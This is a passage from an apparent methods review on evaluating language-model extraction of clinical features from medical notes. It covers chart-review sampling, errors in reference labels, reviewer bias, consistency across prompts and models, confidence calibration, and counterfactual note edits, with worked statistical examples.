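| Dilation and curettage (clearing the womb with an instrument) | 122 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Manual removal of the placenta | 110 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Uterine rupture | 5 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The model flagged uterine rupture in 14 notes and was right about five. In most of the false positives, it relied on the word "rupture" where the annotators inferred that the note meant rupture of the membranes, which is part of normal labour. A prompt that explicitly excludes rupture of the membranes might fix this.

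The errors about the placenta had a different cause. The model often reported manual removal in notes that described a curettage. Doctors commonly try manual removal before they resort to curettage, so the model's answer is right for the many patients who have both, but wrong for those who had only the curettage. This resembles an "enlarged heart" feature that tracks heart failure. Somebody has to read the notes to distinguish this error from the one about membranes, because a count of false positives would not separate them.

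Readers also saw why the model missed some details. One note used the shorthand "500ccf/b d&c for retained POC" to record a blood loss of 500 mL followed by a curettage for retained tissue. The model identified the retained tissue but missed the blood loss and the curettage.

Such errors affect the study's results. Among the 2,270 deliveries that the method identified as haemorrhages, the model flagged uterine rupture in 106, or 4.7%. If only 36% of those flags were right, as in the reviewed notes, about 38 of the women had a rupture.

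### How many charts, and which ones

The model's sensitivity for uterine rupture was 1.00, but this was calculated from five cases. A model that finds 55% of ruptures would find all five about one time in 20 (0.55^5 = 0.05).

To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a review needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

cases. For a sensitivity near 0.9 and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. All of them must be patients who have the condition, because the others contribute nothing to an estimate of sensitivity. If 2% of patients have it, a random sample needs some 6,900 charts to include 138 of them. With a margin of 10 points, 35 cases and about 1,700 charts would do.

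Few teams have enough expert time to review every chart. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (Klusty, Solie and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Kentucky, reports that expert review took about 30 minutes per patient. At that pace, one reader would need 3,450 hours to review 6,900 charts, and a second independent reader would double the total.

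Schwethelm and colleagues used the same formula when they tested MIMIC-Note-Extract. They expected an accuracy of 80% and accepted a margin of error of 6 percentage points, which gave a sample of 171 discharge summaries for each section, such as past medical history or allergies. That is enough to estimate how many of a section's entries are right overall, but too few to estimate accuracy for a single condition that appears in only three or four summaries.

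Many teams therefore sample notes in which they expect to find cases. Alsentzer and colleagues reviewed only notes from patients with a haemorrhage code, and 102 of these notes (8.7%) mentioned retained tissue. The PPV was 0.93 in that sample, but if 1% of all delivery notes mentioned retained tissue, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 0.56. The specificity might be higher in ordinary deliveries, though, because fewer of those notes describe procedures that resemble the one in question.

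Sampling by code can also affect the measured sensitivity. About half of the haemorrhages that the team confirmed in its separate check of 300 notes had no code. If doctors wrote less about the bleeding in those cases, the model may miss more of them than the reviewed sample suggests.

Some reviews include only the notes that the model flagged. McInerney and colleagues (2024) used Flan-T5-XXL to find reports with a confident diagnosis of cancer, pneumonia or pulmonary oedema, then trained a risk prediction model on these labels. Clinicians checked the reports in which Flan-T5-XXL had found one of the three, judging whether the diagnosis was definite in that report and whether an earlier report had probably already contained it. For all three conditions, about 80% or more of the labels were correct.

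This is the model's precision. The review doesn't measure recall, so a model that found only the most obvious half of the pneumonia cases could score just as well. During training, the patients it missed would count as not having pneumonia.

The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers. Kappa was 0.68 when the four clinicians had to separate correct labels that came on time, correct labels that came late, and wrong labels, and 0.86 when they only had to separate correct from wrong. But the four had only eight labels in common, so a single dissenting answer out of 32 can lower kappa from 1 to 0.86.

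Reviewing flagged and unflagged notes separately and weighting the results takes fewer chart reviews than a random sample. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 300 of 10,000 notes. The team reads 150 of the 300 and finds that 105 are right, which suggests 210 true positives in all. It also reads 500 of the 9,700 "no" notes and finds two missed cases, which suggests about 39 missed cases in all. The estimated sensitivity is 210/(210 + 39) = 0.84, based on 650 reviewed charts.

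The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two missed cases. Finding two in 500 notes is compatible with about 5 to 140 missed cases among the 9,700, so the true sensitivity could lie between 0.60 and 0.98. The team can narrow this range by grouping the "no" notes by how likely a miss is, for example by whether they have a matching code or keyword, and reading more notes from the likelier groups. It must still draw notes at random within each group and weight each group's results by its size.

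### Recent results

The largest recent comparison comes from Calgary, where reviewers had recorded the coexisting illnesses of 10,659 adults admitted to one hospital between 2017 and 2022. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, tried to reproduce this chart review with several open models. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Dementia-R1*, used a model to extract scores on three scales of cognitive decline from the notes of a Korean hospital, and a clinician checked the results in 200 notes for each scale. Klusty and colleagues looked for five conditions in the records of 100 patients. Schwethelm and colleagues had three doctors check the entries their models had extracted.

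| Study | Model | Sample | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | 10,659 patients | Earlier chart review | Mean sensitivity 0.96, mean PPV 0.70 |
| Martin and colleagues | phi 4 | 10,659 patients | Earlier chart review | Mean sensitivity 0.81, mean PPV 0.77 |
| Klusty and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 100 patients | Experts' own labels | F1 from 0.30 (stroke) to 0.85 (spinal cord injury) |
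| Schwethelm and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 171 summaries per section | Doctors who checked the model's entries | 92.2% to 99.8% of entries correct |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 600 notes | Clinician who checked the model's values | 98.2% of values correct |

The scores are highest in the two studies whose reviewers checked the model's output, and lower where people had labelled the charts independently. Part of the gap may be due to reviewers seeing the model's answers. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since copying a test score is easier than deciding from a whole record whether a patient has had a stroke. The Calgary and Kentucky teams also tested models that are now well behind the best.

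In Calgary, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, had a mean sensitivity of 0.97 but a PPV of only 0.4, so on average six in ten of its "yes" answers were wrong. Llama-3-70B found almost as many cases with far fewer false positives. Martin and colleagues report that results varied considerably between conditions and that each model had its own quirks. A model that does well on average may therefore still do poorly on a particular feature.

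In Kentucky, the experts judged that six of the 100 patients had had a stroke. The model found three of them and wrongly flagged 11 others. Its accuracy was 0.86, below the 0.94 it would have scored by always answering "no".

Kim and colleagues do not report how many of their 600 notes contained a score. When a note had no score, the model was counted as correct if it returned none. The model did best, at 99.5%, on the Clinical Dementia Rating, which appears less often in the patients' records than the other two scales. If only 20 of the 200 notes contained this rating, a model that never extracted anything would be right 90% of the time.

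In three of the 11 errors, the model supplied a value when the note only named the scale. In four others, it assigned a score to the wrong scale. For example, it took "GDS" to mean the Geriatric Depression Scale when the clinician meant the Global Deterioration Scale, which stages dementia. Kim and colleagues describe the errors as random, but an abbreviation with two meanings could cause the same error in other notes.

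MIMIC-Note-Extract scores each entry, such as one drug or one past illness, and counts an entry that the model left out as an error. For past medical history, 95.2% of entries were correct, but the whole section was right in only 72.8% of summaries, since a summary can contain many entries. Omissions were the most common error (231), followed by wrong details such as a dose or category (157). The doctors found only 14 fabrications among 13,744 judgements.

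The doctors also marked 992 entries as ambiguous, and Schwethelm and colleagues left these out of the accuracy calculation. Among discharge medications, 24% of entries were ambiguous, largely because one doctor used this label whenever the source did not state a drug's strength, while the others approved such entries. The reported accuracy for that section is 97.2%, but it would be about 74% if every ambiguous entry were an error. The true figure is probably much closer to 97.2%, but the gap shows how much the result can depend on how one reviewer interprets the rules.

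### Concepts that a note only implies

A note may record a body mass index of 37 and never mention obesity. *MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) tests concepts that readers have to infer in this way. The researchers started with diagnosis and procedure codes from MIMIC-IV and asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o3, whether the discharge summary supported each code. They kept a code as a candidate positive only if both models answered no. They then added concepts that were not coded for that hospital stay, some of them close in meaning to one that was. Two annotators with medical training judged each pair of note and concept, and another expert checked their decision. In the final set, 352 of the 823 pairs are supported.

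The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, reached an F1 of 0.62. That score does not measure how often they miss implied diagnoses in ordinary notes, because two earlier models had already failed on every candidate positive. F1 is also hard to interpret here because answering "yes" to all 823 pairs would score 0.60. GPT-5 scored only 0.56, but it answered 66% of the pairs correctly, compared with 43% for answering "yes" every time. GPT-5's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.29.

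The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The standard prompt described concepts as explicit, implicit or unrelated, and gave the example of a low haemoglobin level that suggests anaemia. With this prompt, GPT-5 found 175 of the 352 supported concepts and had 102 false positives. When the team removed these categories from the prompt, GPT-5 found only 85 and had 86 false positives. A model may therefore miss implied diagnoses because the prompt did not mention that concepts could be implicit.

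Whether a model should infer a diagnosis from indirect evidence depends on the intended concept. One summary listed calcium acetate, valganciclovir and furosemide but did not mention kidney failure, so GPT-5 answered that it did not support the diagnosis. The experts disagreed because the three drugs together strongly suggest kidney failure. GPT-5 would have been right under the rule of Huang and colleagues, who forbid their model to infer a diagnosis from medication alone. Both rules are reasonable, but if the written definition does not specify which one applies, reviewers will decide case by case, and their disagreements will look like model errors.

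GPT-5 also gave an answer that is wrong under either rule. It answered "yes" for an old myocardial infarction (a past heart attack) because a summary contained the words "myocardial infarction", but the doctors had been considering a current heart attack and thought it unlikely. This is the same kind of shortcut as going from "rupture" to uterine rupture.

### When the reference is wrong

Human labels contain errors, and comparisons with a model can expose them. In the study by Klusty and colleagues, the model identified several events that the annotators had missed, and experts confirmed them on a second reading. An independent reviewer had also rechecked 10% of the charts. The number of reference cases is unclear. The team selected patients by their codes for traumatic spinal cord injury, and experts confirmed the injury in 61 of 100 patients according to the published table, but in 51%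 according to the text.

McInerney and colleagues describe a similar case in CHiLL, although the label there came from a program, CheXpert. Their prediction model reported oedema (fluid in the lungs) for an X-ray report that CheXpert had marked as negative. The radiologist read the report and concluded that the model was right.

Findings like these support the view that models now match the people who abstract charts, although re-reading only the disputed cases favours the model. If experts are wrong in many of the disputes, the model's score against their labels understates its accuracy.

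Suppose a reader and a model each answer a yes/no question about 1,000 notes:

| | Notes |
|---|---|
| Both right | 915 |
| Only the reader right | 45 |
| Only the model right | 25 |
| Both wrong | 15 |

With the reader's answers as the reference, the model appears to be right in 930 of 1,000 notes, or 93.0%, which is below its true accuracy of (915 + 25)/1,000 = 94.0%. An expert then re-reads the 70 notes on which the model and the reader disagree, and decides every one correctly. The expert changes the reference in 25 notes, always in the model's favour, which raises the model's score to 95.5%. This score is too high because the expert did not re-read the 15 notes that both the model and the reader got wrong, so they still count as correct. The reader was right in 96.0% of notes, more than the model.

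Shared errors are likely because the same passage can mislead both an annotator and the model. Huang and colleagues reduce the problem by using two annotators, so a case escapes the third reviewer only if both annotators and the model make the same mistake. Re-reading a random sample of the notes on which everyone agreed would help further. In the example, the agreed answer is wrong for 15 of 930 such notes, so a sample of 200 would contain about three errors, enough to show that the corrected score is too high.

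To show that a model matches human abstractors, a study also needs a score for the humans. In Kentucky, the experts' labels were the reference, so the experts had no score. Studies sometimes use agreement between readers instead. In MIMIC-Note-Extract, two doctors who checked the same past medical history gave the same verdict on 90% of its entries, but they agreed on every entry in only 56% of summaries. These figures measure how consistently doctors judge a model's list, and doctors might agree less if they had to write the list themselves. In a fair comparison, the model and a human abstractor would extract the values from the same charts, and reviewers would judge both without knowing which was which.

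### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Checking an answer is much quicker than producing one, so many teams show reviewers the model's output. The doctors who checked MIMIC-Note-Extract saw the source text and the extracted entries side by side. In one summary, the source listed "Stents x2" and the model wrote "Coronary Artery Stents". A reviewer marked this as a fabrication because the source did not say where the stents were. A tired reviewer could easily have accepted it, since stents are commonly placed in the coronary arteries. Omissions are even harder to notice because nothing in the model's list points to them.

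If a model is wrong about 8% of entries and reviewers miss a quarter of those errors, the reported error rate will be 6%. Agreement between reviewers does not rule out missed errors, because two people who see the same plausible but wrong answer may both accept it, which raises their agreement as well as the model's score.

Highlighted text can have a similar effect. In the haemorrhage study, a keyword search marked possible mentions of each feature before the annotator began, and the annotator confirmed or rejected them. Alsentzer and colleagues found that this made the work faster and helped annotators find more mentions, but they warn that people may rely on the highlights too much. A misspelt term that the search, the annotator and the model all missed would not count as a model error. Showing reviewers the passage on which a model based its answer carries the same risk, because it draws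 their attention away from the rest of the note.

We have some direct evidence that clinicians change their judgements after seeing a model's output. In a 2024 study by McInerney and colleagues, clinicians first estimated a patient's risk of three conditions from the record alone, to avoid bias, and then saw the model's predictions and the evidence it had produced. In seven instances, a clinician revised an estimate. Two of these changes raised the estimate for a condition that the model later found in the patient's record, and the other five concerned other conditions. The model had invented all or part of five pieces of evidence, and clinicians had rated three of those five as useful. The clinicians were assessing risk and had only a few minutes per patient, so the numbers do not carry over directly to a careful chart review.

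A team can measure the effect by hiding the model's answers for a random part of the sample until reviewers have labeled those charts. If reviewers find errors in 8% of answers when they label the chart first and in 5% when they see the answer from the start, the difference is an estimate of how many errors they overlook when they see the answer first. The team can then use the blind part to correct the score for the rest, though reviewers will take longer to read the charts in the blind part.

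## Consistency and confidence of the model's answers

Chart review takes too long to repeat for every feature and every change of prompt. A program can instead ask the same question several times, in different wordings or of different models, and compare the answers without a reference standard. It can also record the model's confidence in each answer.

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement between runs under identical conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement between runs with different prompts. Runs under identical conditions can differ because language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for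 Information Extraction*, a tutorial on behavioural health notes, warns that at temperatures above zero, repeated runs on the same text may give different values.

A model's answers can vary widely between sessions. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, three models extracted data from published studies in repeated sessions. Mean consistency was 76% to 91% for background data but 45% to 66% for outcome data. Those models are now old, and research articles are not clinical notes, but the results show that a model can be much more consistent on some variables than on others.

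### Three prompts and two model sizes

Murin ran both GPT-5.4 nano and the larger GPT-5.4 on 1,500 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with each of three prompts. The models answered "yes", "no" or "not documented" for 17 features, such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury, lived alone or had home nursing ordered at discharge. One prompt explained the task in prose, another told the model to find evidence for each feature before answering, and the third was a questionnaire. Murin set the temperature to zero, so chance played little part in the differences between answers.

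Murin calculated kappa for each feature and each pair of prompts, then did the same for the two models under a single prompt. These are the medians:

| Comparison | Kappa with three answers | Kappa after merging "no" and "not documented" |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Between prompts, GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Between models, same prompt | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

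In a larger set of 6,500 summaries, the small model's answers differed between prompts 24,523 times. Of these disagreements, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Merging "no" with "not documented" left 7,688 disagreements. Merging any two categories can only reduce the number of disagreements, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose.

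Merging "no" and "not documented" into one answer raised the larger model's kappa by 0.23 and the smaller model's by only 0.12. This is evidence against one passage in which Murin suggests that the larger model rarely confuses the two. Across prompts, the larger model was more consistent about whether a finding was present, but less consistent about whether to answer "no" or "not documented" when it was not. For acute kidney injury, its kappa was 0.40 below the smaller model's with three answers and 0.06 above it after merging.

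The models also chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories. With GPT-5.4, changing the prompt changed the choice in 11% to 12% of notes. Changing the model but keeping the prompt changed it in 46% to 48%. The contrast is smaller for GPT-5.4 nano, whose choice changed with the prompt in 26% to 32% of notes. Part of the difference between the models comes from catch-all categories such as "other", which made up 44% of nano's admission labels and 26% of GPT-5.4's.

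The answers might have agreed less if three teams had written the prompts independently, because during development an automatic procedure rewrote the questionnaire where its answers differed from those of the other two prompts. On the 150 notes used for this step, the rewriting cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75.

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared 15 models and six prompting strategies on medical reports from six clinical settings, and concluded that the task affected performance more than model size or prompting strategy did. This does not contradict Murin, because the study measured the models' performance, not how often they agreed. Two models that are each right about 90% of notes can still disagree on as many as 20%.

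A newer model can be worse at extracting features than an older one. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* tested 12 models on yes/no questions about notes from patients with interstitial lung disease. Seven were about as accurate as specialist clinicians, who scored 96.2%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Companies regularly withdraw old versions, so Murin advises researchers to use a fixed model version or host a model themselves, and to repeat the consistency checks whenever they change the model.

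### A denied finding and a silent note

All three of Murin's prompts told the model not to answer "no" merely because a note fails to mention something. But their rules differed for some features, such as long-standing cognitive impairment, which includes dementia. If a patient became delirious in hospital and the note did not mention dementia, the prose prompt called for "no", the evidence-first prompt allowed "no" or "not documented", and the questionnaire's general rule led to "not documented". A model could follow every prompt and still give different answers, so some of the inconsistency came from the prompts.

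"Patient denies chest pain" records that somebody asked about chest pain and the patient had none. If the note does not mention chest pain, the patient may have had none, nobody may have asked, or the clinician may not have written down the answer. How much an omission reveals depends on the finding. A discharge summary could easily leave out whether the patient lives alone, but it would rarely leave out septic shock, so not mentioning septic shock is good evidence that the patient did not have it.

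Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries record that the patient lives alone, 300 record that the patient lives with someone, and 600 do not mention it. If the researcher counts "not documented" as "no", the estimated share of patients who live alone is 10%. If the researcher leaves out the 600, the estimate is 25%. Both could be wrong, because clinicians may be more likely to record living arrangements when they are worried about how a patient will manage at home. The query therefore has to define "no", and the analysis has to use the same definition.

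The choice can also affect decisions about individual patients. The HEART score for chest pain puts patients with 0 to 3 points at low risk and those with 4 to 6 at moderate risk. If a note documents 2 points and omits troponin, a blood test worth up to 2 more, the total could be from 2 to 4. A program that treats the missing test as normal will put the patient at low risk.

In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested an alternative on 1,200 synthetic emergency notes and six clinical scores. A language model marked each score's inputs as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated which score values were still possible, and sent a question to a simulated clinician only if the answer could change the risk category.

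| Handling of missing inputs | Correct category | Category too low |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when it matters | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| Treat as normal | 91.2% | 8.5% |

By design, half of these notes lacked enough information to determine the category, so the 8.5% is not an estimate for ordinary practice. But real text often lacked it too. Only 52% of 584 published case reports documented enough to determine the category, and for the HEART score only 13% did.

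A researcher who works with old records cannot ask anyone about what was not documented. If the analysis only needs to identify "yes" answers, merging "no" and "not documented" is reasonable, and Murin recommends it for features where the model cannot tell the two apart consistently. If the analysis depends on true absence, "not documented" should stay a missing value. Murin merged answers the models had already given, so the higher kappas do not show how consistent the models would be if a prompt offered only "yes" and "no", as CHiLL's did.

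### Consistent answers can be wrong

When two versions of a query mean the same thing, disagreement between their answers sets a minimum error rate. If the answers differ on a share d of notes, at least one answer is wrong for each of those notes, so the two error rates add up to at least d and the worse version is wrong on at least d/2 of all notes. The two GPT-5.4 models chose different main reasons for admission in about 47% of notes, so at least one model was wrong on 23% or more of all notes.

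This argument assumes that the question has one right answer for every note. A patient may come in with pneumonia and worsening heart failure, and clinicians could reasonably disagree about which was the main reason for the visit. In that case the problem is with the query, and a rule for choosing between several reasons would help more than a better model.

Inconsistency can show where such rules are missing. In Murin's data, pairs of prompts produced the same answer for 96% to 97% of notes when the question was whether a patient was independent, needed some assistance or was fully dependent. Agreement was only 70% to 84% for the patient's condition at discharge. The categories for that question included "stable", "improved" and "unchanged", and many patients fit more than one. Answers hardly ever differed for patients who had died.

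Agreement between versions, however, puts no upper limit on error, because they can all make the same mistake, such as confusing rupture of the membranes with uterine rupture. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) explains that consistency only measures how likely an answer is compared with the same model's other answers. A model that favours common illnesses such as flu too strongly can repeat the wrong diagnosis on every run.

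Comparing answers from different models is a stricter test than rewording the prompt, because two models are less likely to rely on the same shortcut. They may still do so, since they learn from much of the same text.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. To measure this, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

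ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and confidence_b is the bin's mean confidence. Suppose 600 answers have a mean confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while 400 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Calculating it requires reference values, although the confidence itself does not.

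Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help a reviewer find errors. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help a reviewer decide which answers to check. Confidence helps with this only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. AUROC measures this if right answers count as cases and wrong answers as non-cases.

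CHiLL's continuous value is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and is meant to preserve the model's uncertainty. McInerney and colleagues say this is why continuous values outperformed binary ones, by between 0.023 AUROC for predicting readmission and 0.088 for predicting death in hospital.

But a continuous value can improve a prediction without being a better measure of the feature. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bird without a grey breast. A person would record 0 for "grey breast", but a model might give 0.2 because the bird has a grey head. The 0.2 helps identify the species, but it doesn't describe the breast. Similarly, a note that mentions heart failure might raise the value for "enlarged heart" from 0 to 0.2 and improve a prediction of death.

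The continuous value also hides cases in which the model assigns little probability to either answer. If p(yes) = 0.02 and p(no) = 0.01, the value is 0.67, although 97% of the probability is on other tokens, perhaps the beginning of "Not mentioned". A team can detect these cases by storing the sum p(yes) + p(no) with each value and checking the notes where the sum is low. If missing information is the cause, adding "not documented" to the permitted answers may fix the problem.

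Another difficulty is that averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty about an answer of several tokens. In an example from *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, a model wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which it produced in five tokens. It was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant", but the rest followed almost automatically, so the average probability of 0.754 mostly reflects how easy the term was to complete.

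### How well confidence predicts errors

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, measured how well token probabilities were calibrated on drug labels and chest X-ray reports. GPT-4.1 was slightly underconfident on most sections of the drug labels, with an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.018, although another language model judged which of those answers were right. GPT-4.1 (ECE 0.147) and Llama 4 Maverick (ECE 0.085) were both overconfident on 100 chest X-ray reports that physicians had labelled. A model's calibration on one type of document may therefore not carry over to another.

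Both models did worst on findings that the radiologist had hedged with phrases such as "cannot exclude". Only 31% of GPT-4.1's "uncertain" labels were correct, and its ECE for them was 0.525. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* reports a similar weakness in GPT-4o, which extracted labels from X-ray reports with 98% to 99% accuracy but identified only some of the cases that people had marked as uncertain. A model's doubt about its answer is different from a doctor's doubt about a finding, and a low probability does not reliably indicate that the doctor hedged.

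When a model does not provide token probabilities, researchers can ask it to state its confidence as a number, but this works less well. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested how well each measure separated right from wrong answers to medical exam questions. Depending on the model, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability and 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.124. One model, Grok, rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for 69% of its answers.

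Agreement between repeated runs is another possible measure of confidence. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared all three measures on data that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices. The AUROC was 0.705 for token probability, 0.692 for stated confidence and 0.744 for agreement between five runs, which is a small gain for five times as many runs. A classifier that combined 40 signals, including whether a second, differently designed reading of the invoice gave the same value, reached 0.928. Many of the other signals measured the quality of the scanned image, which would not help with notes that are already text.

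Stated probabilities can still contain useful information. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three models assign probabilities to categories in social science texts, then used either the probabilities or the most likely category as the outcome in a regression. Without correction, the probabilities gave more accurate results in only five of nine comparisons. After correction with a sample of human labels, they were more accurate in all nine. The gain was sometimes below 1%, but keeping the probabilities takes almost no extra effort.

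### Choosing which notes to review

If confidence predicts errors well enough, a team can accept the confident answers and have people check the rest. Shrestha and Kim used half of the extracted X-ray findings to set a cut-off meant to keep errors among the accepted ones to 10%. This sent 59.3% of GPT-4.1's findings to reviewers but 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's, although the two models extracted findings about equally well. On the other half of the data, 12.4% and 13.0% of the accepted findings were wrong. No cut-off could reduce the errors to 5% for either model. The scoring was strict, counting a finding as wrong unless its text and label exactly matched the physicians' version.

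Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tested several ways of choosing cases for review. They used GPT-5-mini to identify which drug changes in the treatment histories of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, began a new line of treatment. Clinicians had already judged all 136 patients, so the team could simulate a review and count how many patients clinicians would have to check to reduce the share with an undetected error to 5%.

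| Patients reviewed first | Share reviewed to reach 5% |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on clinicians' corrections | 44.6% |
| Patients known to have errors | 29.8% |

Stated confidence was better than chance, but clinicians' earlier corrections were a better guide. The method groups similar decisions and estimates the probability that the next one is wrong as

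(e + 4π) / (n + 4),

where n is the number of decisions in the group that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how clinicians usually judge that type of change. If π is 0.2 and clinicians have overturned three of six decisions, the estimate is (3 + 0.8)/10 = 0.38. The approach works because errors clustered. Changes that involved a stem cell transplant made up 8.7% of the decisions but 34% of the errors, since the records often do not state whether the transplant was part of the original plan or followed a relapse.

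The study used lists of treatments rather than free-text notes, and it covered only one disease. A team that extracts features from notes could try the same idea by grouping answers by feature and by type of wording, such as "cannot exclude". Once reviewers had overturned a few answers in a group, they would review the rest of that group sooner.

Reviewing only low-confidence answers would miss a shortcut that makes the model give wrong answers with high confidence, so a team should also check a random sample of the high-confidence answers. If reviewers find three errors in a sample of 200, the estimated error rate among high-confidence answers is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 4.3%.

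## Editing notes to see what changes the answer

An "enlarged heart" feature that tracks heart failure is wrong only for patients who have one condition without the other, and a sample may contain few of them. A researcher can create such cases by taking a note that mentions both conditions, deleting every sign of the enlarged heart while leaving the evidence of heart failure, and asking the question again. If the answer is still "yes", something else in the note is producing it.

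Edits that delete the evidence, negate it, attribute it to a relative or move it to the past should change the answer. Other edits should make no difference, such as adding an irrelevant sentence or changing the patient's sex or race. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains why the effects of such changes are easier to study in models than in people. We can't observe the same patient with a different sex, but we can give a model two texts that differ only in the patient's sex. If its answers differ, the edit caused the difference, although the test doesn't show why the model responded to it.

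### Four edits to one note

Suppose a note reads "58-year-old man. Drinks four beers a night. Used cocaine last week." A model is asked "Does the patient currently use illicit drugs?" and can answer "yes", "no" or "not documented". The table compares the correct answers with those of two faulty models. One answers "yes" whenever the note contains the word "cocaine", and the other whenever the note mentions heavy drinking. Each model answers "not documented" otherwise.

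| Edit | Correct answer | Model that looks for "cocaine" | Model that looks for drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| Delete the cocaine sentence | not documented | not documented | yes |
| Change it to "Denies cocaine use" | no | yes | yes |
| Change it to "His brother used cocaine last week" | not documented | yes | yes |
| Delete the drinking sentence | yes | yes | not documented |

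Both faulty models answer correctly on the original note. Deleting the cocaine sentence exposes the model that relies on drinking, but the model that looks for the word "cocaine" fails only when the note is edited to say that the patient denies using it or that his brother uses it. Real notes cause such errors too. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, false positives often came from complicated negation, as when a patient denied a family history of heart disease but mentioned a grandfather's heart attack.

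Moving the evidence to the past changes the correct answer to some queries. Editing the note to say "Used cocaine in college, none since" makes the correct answer "no" if the query asks about current drug use, but it is still "yes" if the query asks whether the patient has ever used drugs. Changing "man" to "woman" should not affect the answer to either query.

### Making the edits and measuring their effect

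The researcher first needs a list of cues to test. Clinicians can suggest some, and chart review can turn up others, such as the curettages that a model reported as manual removal of the placenta in the haemorrhage study. *UNMASK* (2026) automates this step for text classifiers by having a language model read batches of unlabelled examples and propose patterns that recur but are not necessary for the task. Editing texts then shows whether the classifier depends on those patterns, but it cannot test cues that are missing from the list.

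The two versions of a note should differ only in the cue. *DeVisE* (2025) changed one vital sign or demographic attribute at a time in MIMIC-IV notes and used a file-comparison program to check that nothing else had changed. Changing a single fact may still require several edits. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) allows an editor to change every repetition of a fact and any statement that would contradict the new version. This matters in hospital records, where clinicians copy a lot of text from earlier notes.

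The model then answers the query for both versions. If b of n answers change from "yes" to "no" and c change from "no" to "yes",

flip rate = (b + c) / n

net effect = (b − c) / n.

Suppose a researcher deletes the mentions of alcohol from 200 notes, and 30 answers about drug use change from "yes" to "no" while 10 change from "no" to "yes". The flip rate is 20%, and the share of "yes" answers falls by 10 percentage points. If 20 answers had changed in each direction, the net effect would be zero, but the edit would still have changed one answer in five.

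Some answers would change without any edit, because even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of gender bias in emergency triage, therefore measures how much answers vary between repeated runs. If 4% of answers in the example change when the researcher runs the model twice on the same note, the edit accounts for roughly 16 of the 20 points. For a continuous feature, the researcher can compare the values directly. A drop from 0.95 to 0.60 after an edit may not change the yes/no answer but can still show that the cue has an effect.

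### Alcohol, smoking and false reports of drug use

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether mentions of alcohol or smoking lead models to report drug use. They used the MIMIC portion of SHAC, a collection of social history notes in which annotators marked each patient's use of drugs, alcohol and tobacco. A model first located any mention of drug use, then chose between "none", "current", "past" and "not applicable". They calculated the false-positive rate, the share of notes with no recorded drug use for which the model chose "current" or "past".

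With no examples in its prompt, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (Llama-70B) had a false-positive rate of 66.2% in notes that recorded alcohol use and 28.8% in notes that did not. For smoking, the rates were 61.1% and 29.8%. Sakib and colleagues published only percentages, but the alcohol rates correspond to 96 of 145 notes with alcohol use and 64 of 222 without.

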